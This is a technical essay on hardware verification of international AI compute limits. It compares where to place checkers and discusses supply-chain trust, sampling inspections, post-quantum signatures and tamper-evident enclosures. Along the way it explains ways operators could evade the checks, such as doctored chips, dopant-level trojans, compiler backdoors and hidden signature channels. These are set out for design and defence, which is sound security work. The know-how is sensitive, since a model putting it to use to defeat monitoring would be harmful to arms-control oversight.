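Building a checker into the accelerator gives the checker the best access to data and makes it hard to remove. But the project then depends on the accelerator's designer, who would have to share proprietary information, repeat the work for each type of accelerator and wait through a manufacturing cycle of several years. This approach also can't cover chips already sold.

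A retrofit avoids most of these problems. Inspectors can study the device on its own, and engineers can adapt it to several kinds of accelerator. A country that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips could fit the device to the chips it has. But adding the retrofit after the accelerator leaves the factory creates another stage of the supply chain to protect. The operator can also attack the connection between the retrofit and the accelerator.

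Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would spread 10,000 tiny licence-checking blocks across a chip, together taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Each block would control some essential logic, so disabling one would not defeat the system. But the blocks would be exposed all over the chip, with no single boundary to protect. Petrie and Aarne warn that hardware integrated this deeply would also be hard for outsiders to audit.

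As a possible compromise, they suggest the open, dedicated block on the accelerator's die. It would keep most of the access and be hard to remove, while giving auditors a limited area to study. But it would be no faster to introduce than other integrated hardware. Inspectors would also have to take apart whole accelerators to check that the factory had followed the published design, which would cost much more than taking apart network cards.

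The choice between the two doesn't have to be permanent for developers. Petrie and Aarne expect that much of the design and code for a network card could later move to other locations, and their plan for an outside project, costing $10 million to $100 million, starts with the card. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an IFP essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million, after which industry would take over. The main uncertainty is whether a retrofit will work with current hardware at short notice. If it won't, Petrie and Aarne say, deployment will have to wait for the accelerator designers, and the retrofit will lose its speed advantage.

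### How long older chips would matter

For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launched. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If work started in October 2026, the previous generation would stop being useful for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034, long after the 2027 goal.

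The second period depends mainly on how fast the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If every chip sold after a certain date had a checker, and growth continued at that rate, chips without one would provide about 11 per cent of total computing power after 2.7 years (1/2.3^2.7) and about 4 per cent after 3.9 years.

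More recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, older chips would fall to the same shares in about 2 to 3 years, and the total estimate would fall to roughly 3 to 7 years. A slower rate is perhaps more realistic, since Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, the total would be about 3.5 to 7.5 years. The new data therefore shorten the original estimate by about three months to a year, much less than the three-year uncertainty about how long the design changes would take.

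Sales of particular chips are less useful evidence. Nvidia launched the H100 in late 2022, according to Epoch AI, and by January 2026 the chip brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But falling sales do not show that operators have stopped using the H100s they own. New generations also take time to reach data centres. Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin rack in January 2026 but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July, according to Epoch AI. An estimate that counts from an announcement could be too short by half a year or more.

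Ansari cites a somewhat longer estimate for metering hardware on the chip. Development would take 18 months to 4 years and sufficiently wide deployment another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their similar upper limits are not independent confirmation.

Chips that are no longer useful at the frontier can still be used to exceed a fixed cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The example site needed 100,000 accelerators, about 0.5% of that total, to reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Older, slower chips could do the same number of operations over a longer period. Under an agreement with a fixed cap, existing chips would therefore have to be fitted with checkers, monitored in some other way or taken out of use.

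For most of those chips, a retrofit would need the help of only a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest would be harder to reach. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and someone would have to locate these chips before fitting them with checkers.

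### Which placement suits which verifier

A reasonable rule is to start with the placement that is quickest to deploy. The parties should move to a slower or more expensive one only if the verifier distrusts something the first placement relies on, or if the prover could evade it without being caught in time.

A cloud customer checking its own workload can usually rely on software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), because it already trusts the chip's maker and doesn't need a record of what runs outside the TEE. A provider that has to report on its customers can rely on its own network cards to measure how many servers each job connects, because the customers have no physical access to the hardware.

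A domestic regulator can also start with TEE software, supported by inspections. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack the checks. But they also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part. If the regulator needs to be sure that no unrecorded work took place, it should require firmware that stops the accelerator when its licence expires. It can require this if the chip's maker is subject to its laws.

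Rival states cannot rely on either of these, because both depend on closed chips and on keys that a company in one of the countries may control. For accelerators already in use, their best option among the six is an open network card in a tamper-evident enclosure, with regular inspections. For later generations, they should ask designers to include an open block on the die. That block matters more if one side might openly abandon the agreement. An operator could then replace the network cards as soon as the inspectors left, unless the enclosure disabled the accelerators first. If Cankaya is right that neither state should trust a digital device it did not build, none of the six placements will satisfy both sides, and each will want its own equipment outside the server.

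## Building a checker that rivals can inspect

Rival states could agree on an open design for a network card, or for a block in a future accelerator, and still disagree about whether the installed chips match it. A checker goes through seven steps from specification to data centre, and someone with access to any of them could hide something there.

| Step | What someone could hide | What check answers it |
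|---|---|---|
| Specification | A loophole in the rules or a weakness in the cryptography | Public review, with a stated reason for every constant |
| Source code and circuit design | A back door, in the source or added by the tools that translate it | Each side translates the source itself and compares results |
| Formal proof | An assumption that leaves out the flaw | Independent proof-checking and a published list of assumptions |
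| Fabrication | Extra or altered circuits | Observers at the factory, and no way for the factory to know where each chip will go |
| Comparison of samples with the design | Doctored chips kept out of the sample, or changes too small to see | Random selection by the verifier, and a manufacturing process coarse enough to photograph |
| Key loading | A copy of the private key, or a key that someone can guess | Keys generated inside the chip |
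| Delivery | A substitute device | Seals, a test of the device's key on arrival and a last round of sampling |

Both sides can repeat the first three steps on their own computers, but from fabrication onwards they rely on physical objects, most of which they will never take apart.

### Flaws in a published design

Publishing a specification doesn't guarantee that reviewers will understand everything in it. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. It used two constants whose origin nobody had explained. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output. NIST withdrew it in 2014. If a checker used a generator like this, one party could guess its private keys.

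Source code has a different weakness, because a chip runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a doctored compiler can add a back door that appears nowhere in the source. To guard against this, each rival can rebuild the agreed compiler using a different one, compile the checker's code on its own machines and confirm that both sides get identical files. Circuit designs go through similar tools, most of which are closed-source and many American, so a Chinese reviewer would want a second tool to confirm that the final layout has the same logic as the published design.

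Formal proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but only in a fairly small program. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code in an operating-system kernel matched their specification. The HACMS project, which Davidad cites as evidence for bug-free software, later used this kernel. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware worked correctly, though later work removed the assumption about the compiler. This effort makes sense for the code that checks updates, protects keys and controls what data may leave the device.

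A proof that a signing program gives the right answer also does not cover how long the program takes or how much power it uses, and either can reveal the key. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the guarantee processor's cryptography to be free of such leaks, and auditors would have to test for them on finished chips.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip. Google launched the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages it. A small RISC-V processor called Ibex runs the software, while other blocks handle encryption, key storage and random numbers. In February 2025 Google announced that production had begun on a version from Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker. OpenTitan is therefore a good starting point for a checker on a separate card.

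Caliptra is a block that companies build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. When a chip starts, Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and signs a report of the measurements. Version 2 adds circuits for newer signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Caliptra would work well as an open block on the accelerator's die, and Nvidia's part in the project might make such a block easier to introduce. A Chinese reviewer may find it less reassuring, since all four founders are American.

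Petrie and Aarne think existing processor designs could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. But both projects mainly establish which software a machine started with. Neither can follow a training run across thousands of accelerators, so engineers would have to add the parts that collect and analyse evidence about the workload.

The published files also leave out some of the finished chip. OpenTitan's flash memory and analogue circuits come from commercial suppliers that do not publish their designs. The analogue circuits include the physical source of randomness and the sensors that detect voltage attacks, which would both be useful targets for a saboteur. A company that adopts Caliptra likewise supplies its own memories and basic circuit cells. Rivals would need to inspect the designs of these parts too, or replace the parts with open ones.

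### Photographing the circuits

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Scanning destroys the chip. Inspectors remove its packaging, strip away its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the layout.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips, made with processes ranging from 90 nanometres, the oldest, to 28 nanometres. One team altered the design files in 40 cases so that they no longer matched the chips, and the other team looked for the differences. It found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. Its software also raised about 500 false alarms while examining more than 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

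Some changes are harder to see. Georg Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how to sabotage a random-number generator by changing only the impurities that give its transistors their electrical properties, not the wiring. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues reported a year later that an electron microscope can reveal these changes too, but inspectors have to know to look for them and do extra work on each chip.

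These results favour making the checker with an older manufacturing process, even though that would make it slower. An older process should be adequate for verifying signatures and comparing hashes, but not for the much more powerful guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne would ideally like. Designers could divide the work between two chips. A slow chip that inspectors can photograph would hold the keys and make the final decisions, while a faster chip would do the heavy arithmetic and the slow chip would test its answers.

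### How many checkers to take apart

If a fraction p of the checkers is doctored and inspectors examine n chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one doctored checker is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1 per cent doctored, a sample of 300 gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. With 10 per cent doctored, a sample of 30 gives about 96 per cent. To be about 95 per cent sure of finding one, inspectors need to examine roughly 3/p checkers. The total number of checkers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

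The right sample size depends on how much cheating would break the rule. At the example site, a cheat who had doctored 1 per cent of the checkers could hide the work of 1,000 accelerators, which would need about 8 years to reach the cap of 10^26 operations. With 10 per cent, the cheat could hide the work of 10,000 and reach the cap in about 290 days. If inspectors are confident they would notice a secret run within a few years by other means, a sample of 30 may be enough.

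But those times are for a run that starts from scratch. An owner who had openly brought a run to 9 × 10^25 operations would need only another 10^25 to reach the cap. The 1,000 hidden accelerators could do that in about 290 days, so inspectors would be wise to take apart 300 checkers, which is still only 0.3 per cent of the total.

The formula also assumes that the scan detects every doctored chip. If it detects only 70 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of the chips are doctored, inspectors would need 42 samples instead of 30. This correction works only if the misses are random. If every doctored chip has the same alteration and the microscope cannot show it, a larger sample doesn't help.

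Sampling protects the verifier much better than it protects the owner. The verifier mainly worries about a large secret run, which would require doctoring thousands of checkers. The owner also worries about spying, and one doctored checker might be enough to steal a valuable model. If only one of 100,000 checkers is doctored, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The owner therefore has to limit what any checker can send out of the building, even if every sampled checker passes inspection.

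### Chips whose purpose the factory cannot predict

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip made of many similar logic blocks that its user connects after manufacture. A file called the configuration determines what the circuit does. Petrie and Aarne give three reasons to use an FPGA for some or all of the checker's logic. Anyone can audit a published configuration. The chip's regular structure might make physical alterations easier to spot. And the parties can switch between configurations with equivalent logic, so an attacker at the factory can't know which blocks will hold the key or check a signature.

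An attacker needs this kind of knowledge to do precise damage. The NSA has been preparing reports on how to assure custom chips, which according to ExecutiveGov will cover how reliably an adversary could direct an attack toward a particular target, effect and time. A factory that makes a fixed-purpose checker knows which circuit to attack, whereas one that makes ordinary FPGAs for thousands of customers doesn't know what circuit a chip will run or who will use it, particularly if the rivals buy the chips on the open market and pick from them at random.

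The main disadvantage is that commercial FPGAs are closed products. Each contains fixed circuits that load the configuration, and a back door in those circuits could change whatever the user loads. A flaw in those circuits can also be permanent. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar (2020) broke the protection on configuration files for a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs, which would let an attacker read and alter a file. No update could repair the fault because it was in the silicon. An FPGA is also slower and uses more power than a custom chip with the same logic.

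### Processors from different makers

Petrie and Aarne also suggest a majority vote among three processors from different manufacturers, which doesn't require anyone to find the hidden circuit. Suppose each processor has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The probability that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, which is about one-seventh of the risk with a single processor.

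Independence is hard to arrange because three makers may use the same layout software, the same open processor design or the same supplier of basic circuits. A flaw in any of these could affect all three chips. If the chance of such a shared flaw is only 1 per cent, the probability of a false majority rises from 0.7 to about 1.7 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the shared flaw. Rivals should therefore look for differences in tools and designs as well as in company names. They also have to trust whatever compares the processors' answers. This can be a very simple circuit, or each processor can sign its own result and the verifier can count the signatures.

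Using three processors instead of one can make secrets less safe. A majority vote can overrule one processor's false answer, but it can't stop a compromised processor from leaking data. If each processor has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised and all three can read the model's weights, the chance that at least one compromised processor has access is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

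A dishonest processor can leak data even when its only output is a signature. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described a case from 1978 in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998). The United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme relied on signed messages, and Simmons realised that some signatures can carry hidden data; ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

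Designers can close this gap by using a signature method with no random choices and having the other processors recompute each signature before it leaves the device. But then all three processors need the same private key, and any of them could leak it. Designers could also require all three to agree before any data leaves, but one faulty processor could then block all output.

The three defences work better together. Suppose a cheat must compromise two processors in the same device to make it give a false answer, and the parties combine chips from different makers at random. To control 10 per cent of the devices through two particular makes, the cheat would have to doctor about 32 per cent of each, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. Scanning eight chips of either make would then have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a doctored one. So for rivals worried about false records, a reasonable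 design has three small processors from different makers, random assembly and a modest number of scans. FPGAs would be a good choice for one or two of the processors. The owner still needs a strict limit on outgoing data.

### Electronics for inspecting warheads

Arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead before the host country dismantles it. The warhead's radiation can provide good evidence, but measuring it in detail would also reveal classified facts about the weapon's design.

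Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. It can test for agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, or compare the measurement with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as a genuine warhead. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation an attribute system that measured a classified weapon component in this way. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed an information barrier so that neither had to accept equipment that only the other understood.

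The host has to be sure that the device cannot leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that its green light is accurate. Each would like to be the last to handle the equipment. A host who supplied the device could hide a switch in it that turns the light green for a fake warhead, and an inspector who supplied it could hide a memory that records the measurement. The inspector also can't take the device home afterwards to examine it, because by then it may contain classified data.

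One way round this is to build several identical copies. Before the measurement, the inspector must choose at random which copy to use on the warhead. The inspector takes others home to examine, but the used copy stays with the host. AI checkers have the same constraint, because a checker that has handled model weights is as sensitive as the weights. Inspectors should therefore take most of their samples when checkers arrive at the data centre, just before installation. They could sample used checkers only if the owner was confident that the devices had erased everything.

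Another way to reduce the inspector's suspicion is to use an old processor. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype inspection device that measures gamma rays and compares them with a template. The device is built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Kütt and Glaser argued that nobody designing the 6502 could have foreseen its use on warheads, so nobody had a reason to hide a back door for that purpose. The chip is also easy to inspect because it has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and they are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope.

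A processor as old as the 6502 would be too slow to monitor an AI cluster directly. Petrie and Aarne describe a network card that handles up to 100 gigabytes of data a second. A 6502 running at one million cycles a second would have to handle up to 100,000 bytes per cycle to keep up. It might still be fast enough to control a low-bandwidth output, such as the few bytes that report whether a site has kept its pledge. The supply of old processors would also become less trustworthy once people knew that inspectors were buying them, because somebody could sell tampered copies. FPGAs bought on the open market are much faster and offer some of the same protection, but their makers have had decades longer to think about espionage.

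Warhead inspection is encouraging evidence that rivals can design a trusted device together. It is weaker evidence that they would rely on one, since no treaty has put an information barrier into routine use on warheads. A checker would also have to run for years in the owner's building, whereas an information barrier makes one measurement at a time while both parties watch.

### Loading the keys and delivering the device

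Even after a chip passes every inspection, it needs a private key so that others can recognise its signatures. A factory that supplied the key could keep a copy and use it to run a fake checker on an ordinary computer. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key pair and release only the public key. Because the chip's source of randomness could be sabotaged, both rivals can also supply secret random numbers for the chip to mix with its own. Nobody can then predict the private key unless they know or can predict every contribution.

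Petrie and Aarne describe another option, a physically unclonable function. The chip derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences that it measures in its own circuits, so scanning equipment cannot read the key passively.

Inspectors record each public key and check that there are as many keys as devices, so that no one can register a key for a checker that exists only in software. When a device reaches the data centre, an inspector sends it a random number to sign and checks the signature against the registered public keys. In the flexHEG design, opening the enclosure erases the private key, so a device that still signs correctly has probably not been opened in transit. This inference depends on how well the enclosure works, which matters even more after installation.

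### Signatures for a device that lasts ten years

Most of today's digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so an attacker with one could work out a private key from its public key. The attacker could then forge a checker's records using that checker's key, or install new firmware on every checker using the key that authorises updates, no matter who holds it.

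The update key is the harder one to replace. When a chip starts, instructions in permanent memory check the signature on its firmware. If that signature method fails, the owner can't safely send a repair, because the chip would also accept a forged one. The parties would have to replace the chips.

US agencies gave this problem new urgency on 2 December 2026, when the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint statement, available on the NSA's website. According to the summary in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the affected systems. They said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges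 agencies to strengthen defenses*), but they wanted upgrades to move faster.

The same day, NSA (2026), in *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, advised buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, since these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It also recommended enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. The advice covers US national security systems and does not mention AI checkers. But its reasoning applies even more strongly to keys fixed in the checkers' hardware, because the checkers would sit inside enclosures designed to disable or expose any device that someone opens. Replacing 100,000 checkers would mean buying new chips and repeating the inspection, key loading and delivery.

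Quantum-resistant algorithms also have uncertainties. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards, including ML-DSA, a signature method based on problems about grids of points called lattices. According to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*, the attack poses no practical threat because it is slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use, but it lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in this type of lattice cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than confidence in any one of them.

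A signature based only on hashes is a safer choice for permanent memory, which can't be changed later. In the simplest version, a signer prepares two secret numbers for each bit of a message and publishes the hashes of both. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published list. Forging a signature would mean finding an input that produces a given hash, and no known quantum method makes that feasible for a strong hash function.

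Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because signing a second would reveal more of the secrets and help a forger. Practical schemes called LMS and XMSS therefore combine many sets under one public key, and the signer must keep an exact count of those already used. The largest standard LMS tree allows about 33 million signatures. A checker that signed a record every second would use them up in just over a year. Firmware needs far fewer signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that checkers might have to install an update every three months, which is 40 updates in ten years.

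The NSA's approved list makes a similar division, with LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware and the strongest version of ML-DSA for general signatures (Stern, 2026). OpenTitan's chip already supports a third hash-based method, SLH-DSA, at startup. It needs no count of past signatures, but it is not on the NSA's list. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the Chinese government may not want to take its algorithms from the NSA anyway. The two sides could settle this by fixing two hash-based checks in permanent memory, one using each side's preferred hash function, and accepting only firmware that passes both.

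The method for signing everyday records can then stay in firmware. If ML-DSA weakens, the parties can replace it through an update protected by the hash-based signatures. Anyone able to exploit the weakness could forge backdated records, so older records would need protection before that became possible. Both sides could keep copies of each record's hash from the day the checker issued it.

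## Connecting the checker to the accelerator and protecting the link

A checker outside the accelerator can monitor it only through data from a wire or a sensor. If the operator can change that data on the way, the checker can sign a false record even when it runs the right code and its key stays secret. A separate checker is useful only if its data is hard to fake and the connection stays protected for years in the operator's building.

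### What each source of data reveals

Petrie and Aarne list five sources that a guarantee processor could use. The sources differ in how much they reveal and how much the checker has to trust the accelerator.

| Source | What it can reveal | What has to work honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's weights and the current state of the work | The accelerator's memory controllers and every component between them and the checker |
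| Instructions | The operations that the accelerator received orders to perform | The accelerator, which has to follow those orders |
| Network traffic | Which accelerators exchange data, how much and, if the checker can decrypt it, what | The checker's position: the data must have no other route |
| Performance counters | The number of operations and the use of memory and connections | The accelerator, almost entirely |
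| Power use | How hard the accelerator is working and perhaps the type of work | The sensor and its wiring |

The most informative data sources tend to require the most trust in the accelerator. A copy of the accelerator's memory could establish which model is running, but the accelerator helps produce that copy and could falsify it. Power use is much harder to fake, but an accelerator may draw about the same power for a forbidden job as for a permitted one.

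Power readings are more useful when the verifier has a declaration to test. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly, or for accelerators that draw more power than the declared work needs. Suppose the declared work at a site should need 80 megawatts but the site draws 100. The owner would then have to explain the extra 20 megawatts. The cause might be innocent, such as inefficient code. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable efficiency among the problems that still need research.

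Network traffic is the best overall source of evidence for a rule about large training runs, because a checker on the path can directly observe what the accelerators send each other. A sensible design would base its record on traffic, use power measurements as an independent check, and test counter readings and reported instructions rather than trust them. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify a whole workload record if the traffic were genuine but the memory readings were not.

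### Putting the checker on the data path

The interlock is flexHEG's answer to false data. In its full form, all data and instructions for the accelerator have to pass through it:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the interlock, which decrypts it and confirms which device sent it.
2. The data waits briefly in a buffer, a small temporary memory.
3. The guarantee processor reads some or all of the buffer and updates its records.
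4. The data continues to the accelerator.
5. Results come back through the buffer, and the interlock encrypts them before they leave the enclosure.

These functions don't depend on the details of the accelerator's circuits, so engineers could adapt the guarantee processor to a new accelerator without learning the manufacturer's secrets. In a simpler version, the interlock only reads the buffer, and other hardware handles encryption.

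The interlock must keep up with the traffic, which is heavier closer to where the chip does its arithmetic. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3,000 gigabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 over the direct connections between GPUs, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. A fast network card carries 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second, about one-thirtieth of the memory traffic, which helps explain why the card is the easiest place for outsiders to start.

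Existing cards still need work. Ramhorst (2026) found in *SCENIC* that commercial cards are fast but offer limited support for customised data processing. His team's research card lets users program the data path itself, but it runs at 200 gigabits a second, a quarter of the speed of the fastest cards Petrie and Aarne describe. Large cloud companies also have their own network management and encryption, which would cost something to replace.

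A network card is also only a partial interlock, because the server's CPU sends the accelerator its instructions and can do so without using the card. In the Blackwell racks that Petrie and Aarne describe, a separate front-end network connects the servers to the internet and to stored copies of the weights, and a third network handles management. Designers would have to put checkers on those networks too, or limit the traffic allowed on them.

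### Forming an encrypted cluster

A checker that controls the encryption keys can also control which accelerators work together. In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne propose, the owner first declares which devices will exchange data, giving each device's identity. Each guarantee processor then does the following:

1. It reads the declaration and lists the devices that it will send data to.
2. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority for the keys and for permission to connect.
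3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
4. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends it.
5. It decrypts the session keys that other devices have sent to it and uses them to read incoming data.

Any device outside the declared group can receive the data but can't read it. If the owner of the example site declares ten groups of 10,000 accelerators each, the guarantee processors can keep the groups separate for all traffic that passes through them. A run confined to one group would take ten times as long to reach the cap as a run on the whole site. O'Gara and colleagues note that this kind of encryption would also protect weights and training data from theft.

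The local table reveals less to outsiders, while the central authority gives the verifier a record of every cluster. If the parties choose the table, each side could publish its own list of keys from the factory so that others can compare the lists.

Every recipient holds a copy of the sender's session key, so the procedure has to limit the damage a single compromised processor can do. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients don't have. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data they carry, so they would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt it.

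Encryption takes a modest amount of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's direct connections to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting traffic towards the wider network about 0.5 per cent. Modern network cards already have circuits for encryption, so the accelerator wouldn't have to do it.

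If the circuits are too slow to authenticate all the traffic, the devices can authenticate a random part of it. The sender and receiver share a secret that determines which blocks carry a real authentication code, and the other blocks carry dummy codes. If the receiver checks one block in 100 and someone alters 300 blocks, the receiver has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing. The chance of noticing a single altered block is 1 per cent, so the most important blocks, such as running totals of operations, need a real code every time. This method also leaves the data readable to anyone on the network.

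Better security for AI models could make the interlock's job harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. A network card would then have access only to the encrypted data and its size, timing and destination. Designers could give the guarantee processor the keys, but that would make the processor a more attractive target for spies. Alternatively, the card could fingerprint the encrypted data while the owner keeps the keys and uses them later if the verifier challenges a record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes this option for traffic at the edge of a data centre.

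### What the interlock leaves unseen

An interlock that nobody can bypass or alter can establish what data entered and left the accelerator, when, and which other devices took part. The verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator for any of this. With this information, the verifier can put an upper limit on the number of accelerators in a run, which is a large part of checking the example pledge.

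The interlock can't show what the accelerator did between input and output. Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator viewed in isolation may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever its larger purpose. An accelerator might also send plausible data that the declared computation didn't produce. To check for this, someone has to repeat part of the computation and compare the results.

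Work that stays within one accelerator, server or rack may never send data through a network card. That gap hardly affects the cap on training runs, but to check which model is running inside a rack, designers would have to put interlocks on the direct connections between GPUs. If each of 72 accelerators transferred data at the H100's rate of 900 gigabytes a second, those interlocks would handle about 65 terabytes a second, nine times as much as the rack's network cards.

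### Recording ten petabytes a second

Even at the network card, the checker has to handle a lot of data. With one card for each of the 100,000 accelerators at the example site, the cards could carry a total of 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) a second. At full speed, that would be 864 exabytes a day, and one card would fill a six-terabyte drive every minute. Real traffic would usually be lower, but the checker has to keep up with the peaks.

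So the checker has to keep hashes and samples of the traffic instead of all of it. Suppose each card computes a 32-byte hash for every gigabyte. At full speed, it would produce 100 hashes a second, or about 276 megabytes a day. Three months of hashes would take up about 25 gigabytes, which fits on a small storage chip. The whole site would produce about 28 terabytes of hashes a day.

A hash is useful only if someone can later produce the matching data. The owner can't store 864 exabytes a day either, so it would have to recreate the traffic by rerunning part of the work from a saved starting point. Larger blocks mean fewer hashes, but also more data to recreate for each check.

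The card can also save a small random sample of the traffic itself. If it saved one megabyte in every million, it would save one every ten seconds, or about 8.6 gigabytes a day. A forbidden job that made up 1 per cent of the card's traffic would appear in about 86 of the 8,640 daily samples. The owner must not be able to predict which pieces the card will save, and the samples have to stay inside the enclosure because they may contain parts of a valuable model. Recognising the forbidden job in those samples is a separate and harder problem.

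### Three kinds of secure enclosure

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the wires, the card or the accelerator. A secure enclosure is meant to justify that assumption, so it has to surround the checker, the accelerator and the connection between them.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark when someone opens it. It may need only numbered seals, locks and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Inspectors must be able to see the marks. In Entrust's nShield Edge, a small commercial device for storing cryptographic keys, hard epoxy covers the sensitive module, but the case hides the epoxy. As Entrust's *Physical Security* explains, the evidence therefore has to come from a seal on the case. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years.

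A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference and acts on it. For example, a fine conductor can run through the walls so that any break changes its electrical resistance. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through the inside of a device and learns the pattern of reflections. A large change in the pattern triggers an alarm. The waves must reach every part of the enclosure, and the system must stay reliable even if an attacker has a replica to practise on. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), addresses both requirements. The sensors also need a battery to keep working when the mains power is off.

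When the alarm goes off, the enclosure can erase its keys, permanently disable the accelerator, or do both. The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues makes erasing the keys standard and disabling the accelerator optional.

The third kind of enclosure is itself a physically unclonable function, which generates its secret key from small electrical differences in a mesh inside the wall. Damage to the mesh changes these differences, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign records with it. This kind of enclosure needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the two. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs data that the key unlocks and that is not available anywhere else. This is hard to arrange if the data is firmware that every accelerator of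 the same model uses.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. It has four levels. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds features that show tampering, such as seals or coatings. Level 3 also requires the device to resist entry and erase its secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction, erase its secrets immediately and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

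In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices with a Level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but their makers had published little about how the protection worked, which would be a problem for rivals who want to inspect the design.

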